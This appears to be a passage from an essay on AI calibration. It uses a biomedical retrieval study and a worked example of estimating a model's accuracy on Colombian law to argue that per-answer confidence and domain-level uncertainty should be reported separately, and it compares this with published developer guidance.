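Someone without checked answers in a domain can still make errors less likely by having the model look things up however confident it is. In the biomedical study by She and colleagues, looking up documents for every specialist question raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%, even though the documents came from medical licensing exam material and did not closely match the questions.

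Looking everything up has a cost. It raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the licensing questions but lowered it by 1.4 on the broader medical ones, perhaps because irrelevant documents misled the model. For a mix of specialist and broader questions, always looking things up would still pay if specialist questions made up more than about 11% of the total:

$$11.2w - 1.4(1 - w) > 0 \quad\text{when}\quad w > 0.11.$$

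Retrieval does not make the model's remaining confidence reliable, and the model still got 74% of the specialist questions wrong. For the lawyer in Bogotá, the greatest benefit of retrieval may be that the model can show her the article of law it relied on, so she can read it herself.

Accuracy in similar domains gives a rough idea of what to expect. Suppose a tester has checked 100 answers on the law of each of five other countries, and the model got 50%, 58%, 62%, 66% and 74% right. The average is 62%. If the tester treats the results as one sample of 500 answers, the 95% interval is 58% to 66%. But that interval describes the average over those five countries. The difference between countries matters more for a sixth. The five results have a standard deviation of 8.9 points, and the usual formula for predicting one more result from five gives

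$$62 \pm 2.78 \times 8.9 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 62 \pm 27,$$

or 35% to 89%. The model's true accuracy on Colombian law, 44%, is inside this range but well outside the narrow one. Even the wide range assumes that Colombia is a typical member of the group. If the tester chose the other five because their laws were easy to find online, the model probably learned more about them too, and 62% is too optimistic.

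Even a wide range can support a decision. A lawyer who would rely on the model only if it were right at least 95% of the time can see from the range that she needs to check its answers. The range also indicates that testing even a few dozen Colombian questions would be worthwhile.

An assistant should state its confidence in an answer separately from any doubt about its accuracy in the domain. For example, it could give an answer with 80% confidence and add that nobody has tested it on Colombian law, and that its accuracy on five other legal systems ranged from 50% to 74%. A single reduced figure, such as 62%, would not show that the doubt applies to all its answers on the subject at once. A user who wants to rely on 100 of those answers needs to know that most of them could be right or most could be wrong.

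Language models may be poor at writing the second part themselves. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) scored how accurately models put likelihood and uncertainty into words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, but no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty, and the lowest scored 0.07. Most models' scores also varied by subject, but not in a consistent pattern. The company that runs the assistant could avoid this problem by writing a notice from its test records and attaching it to every answer in the domain. The model would then not have to judge its own reliability.

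Developers' published guidance for their models deals mainly with confidence in individual statements. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. The
 constitution also lists knowing the limits of one's expertise among the standards of a good professional, which is the closest it comes to addressing domains. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when doing so would affect what the user does, and to consider how harmful a mistake would be. These passages do not require measuring accuracy in each subject. A model whose answers at 80% confidence were right 80% of the time overall could appear to follow either document while getting most questions on Colombian law wrong.
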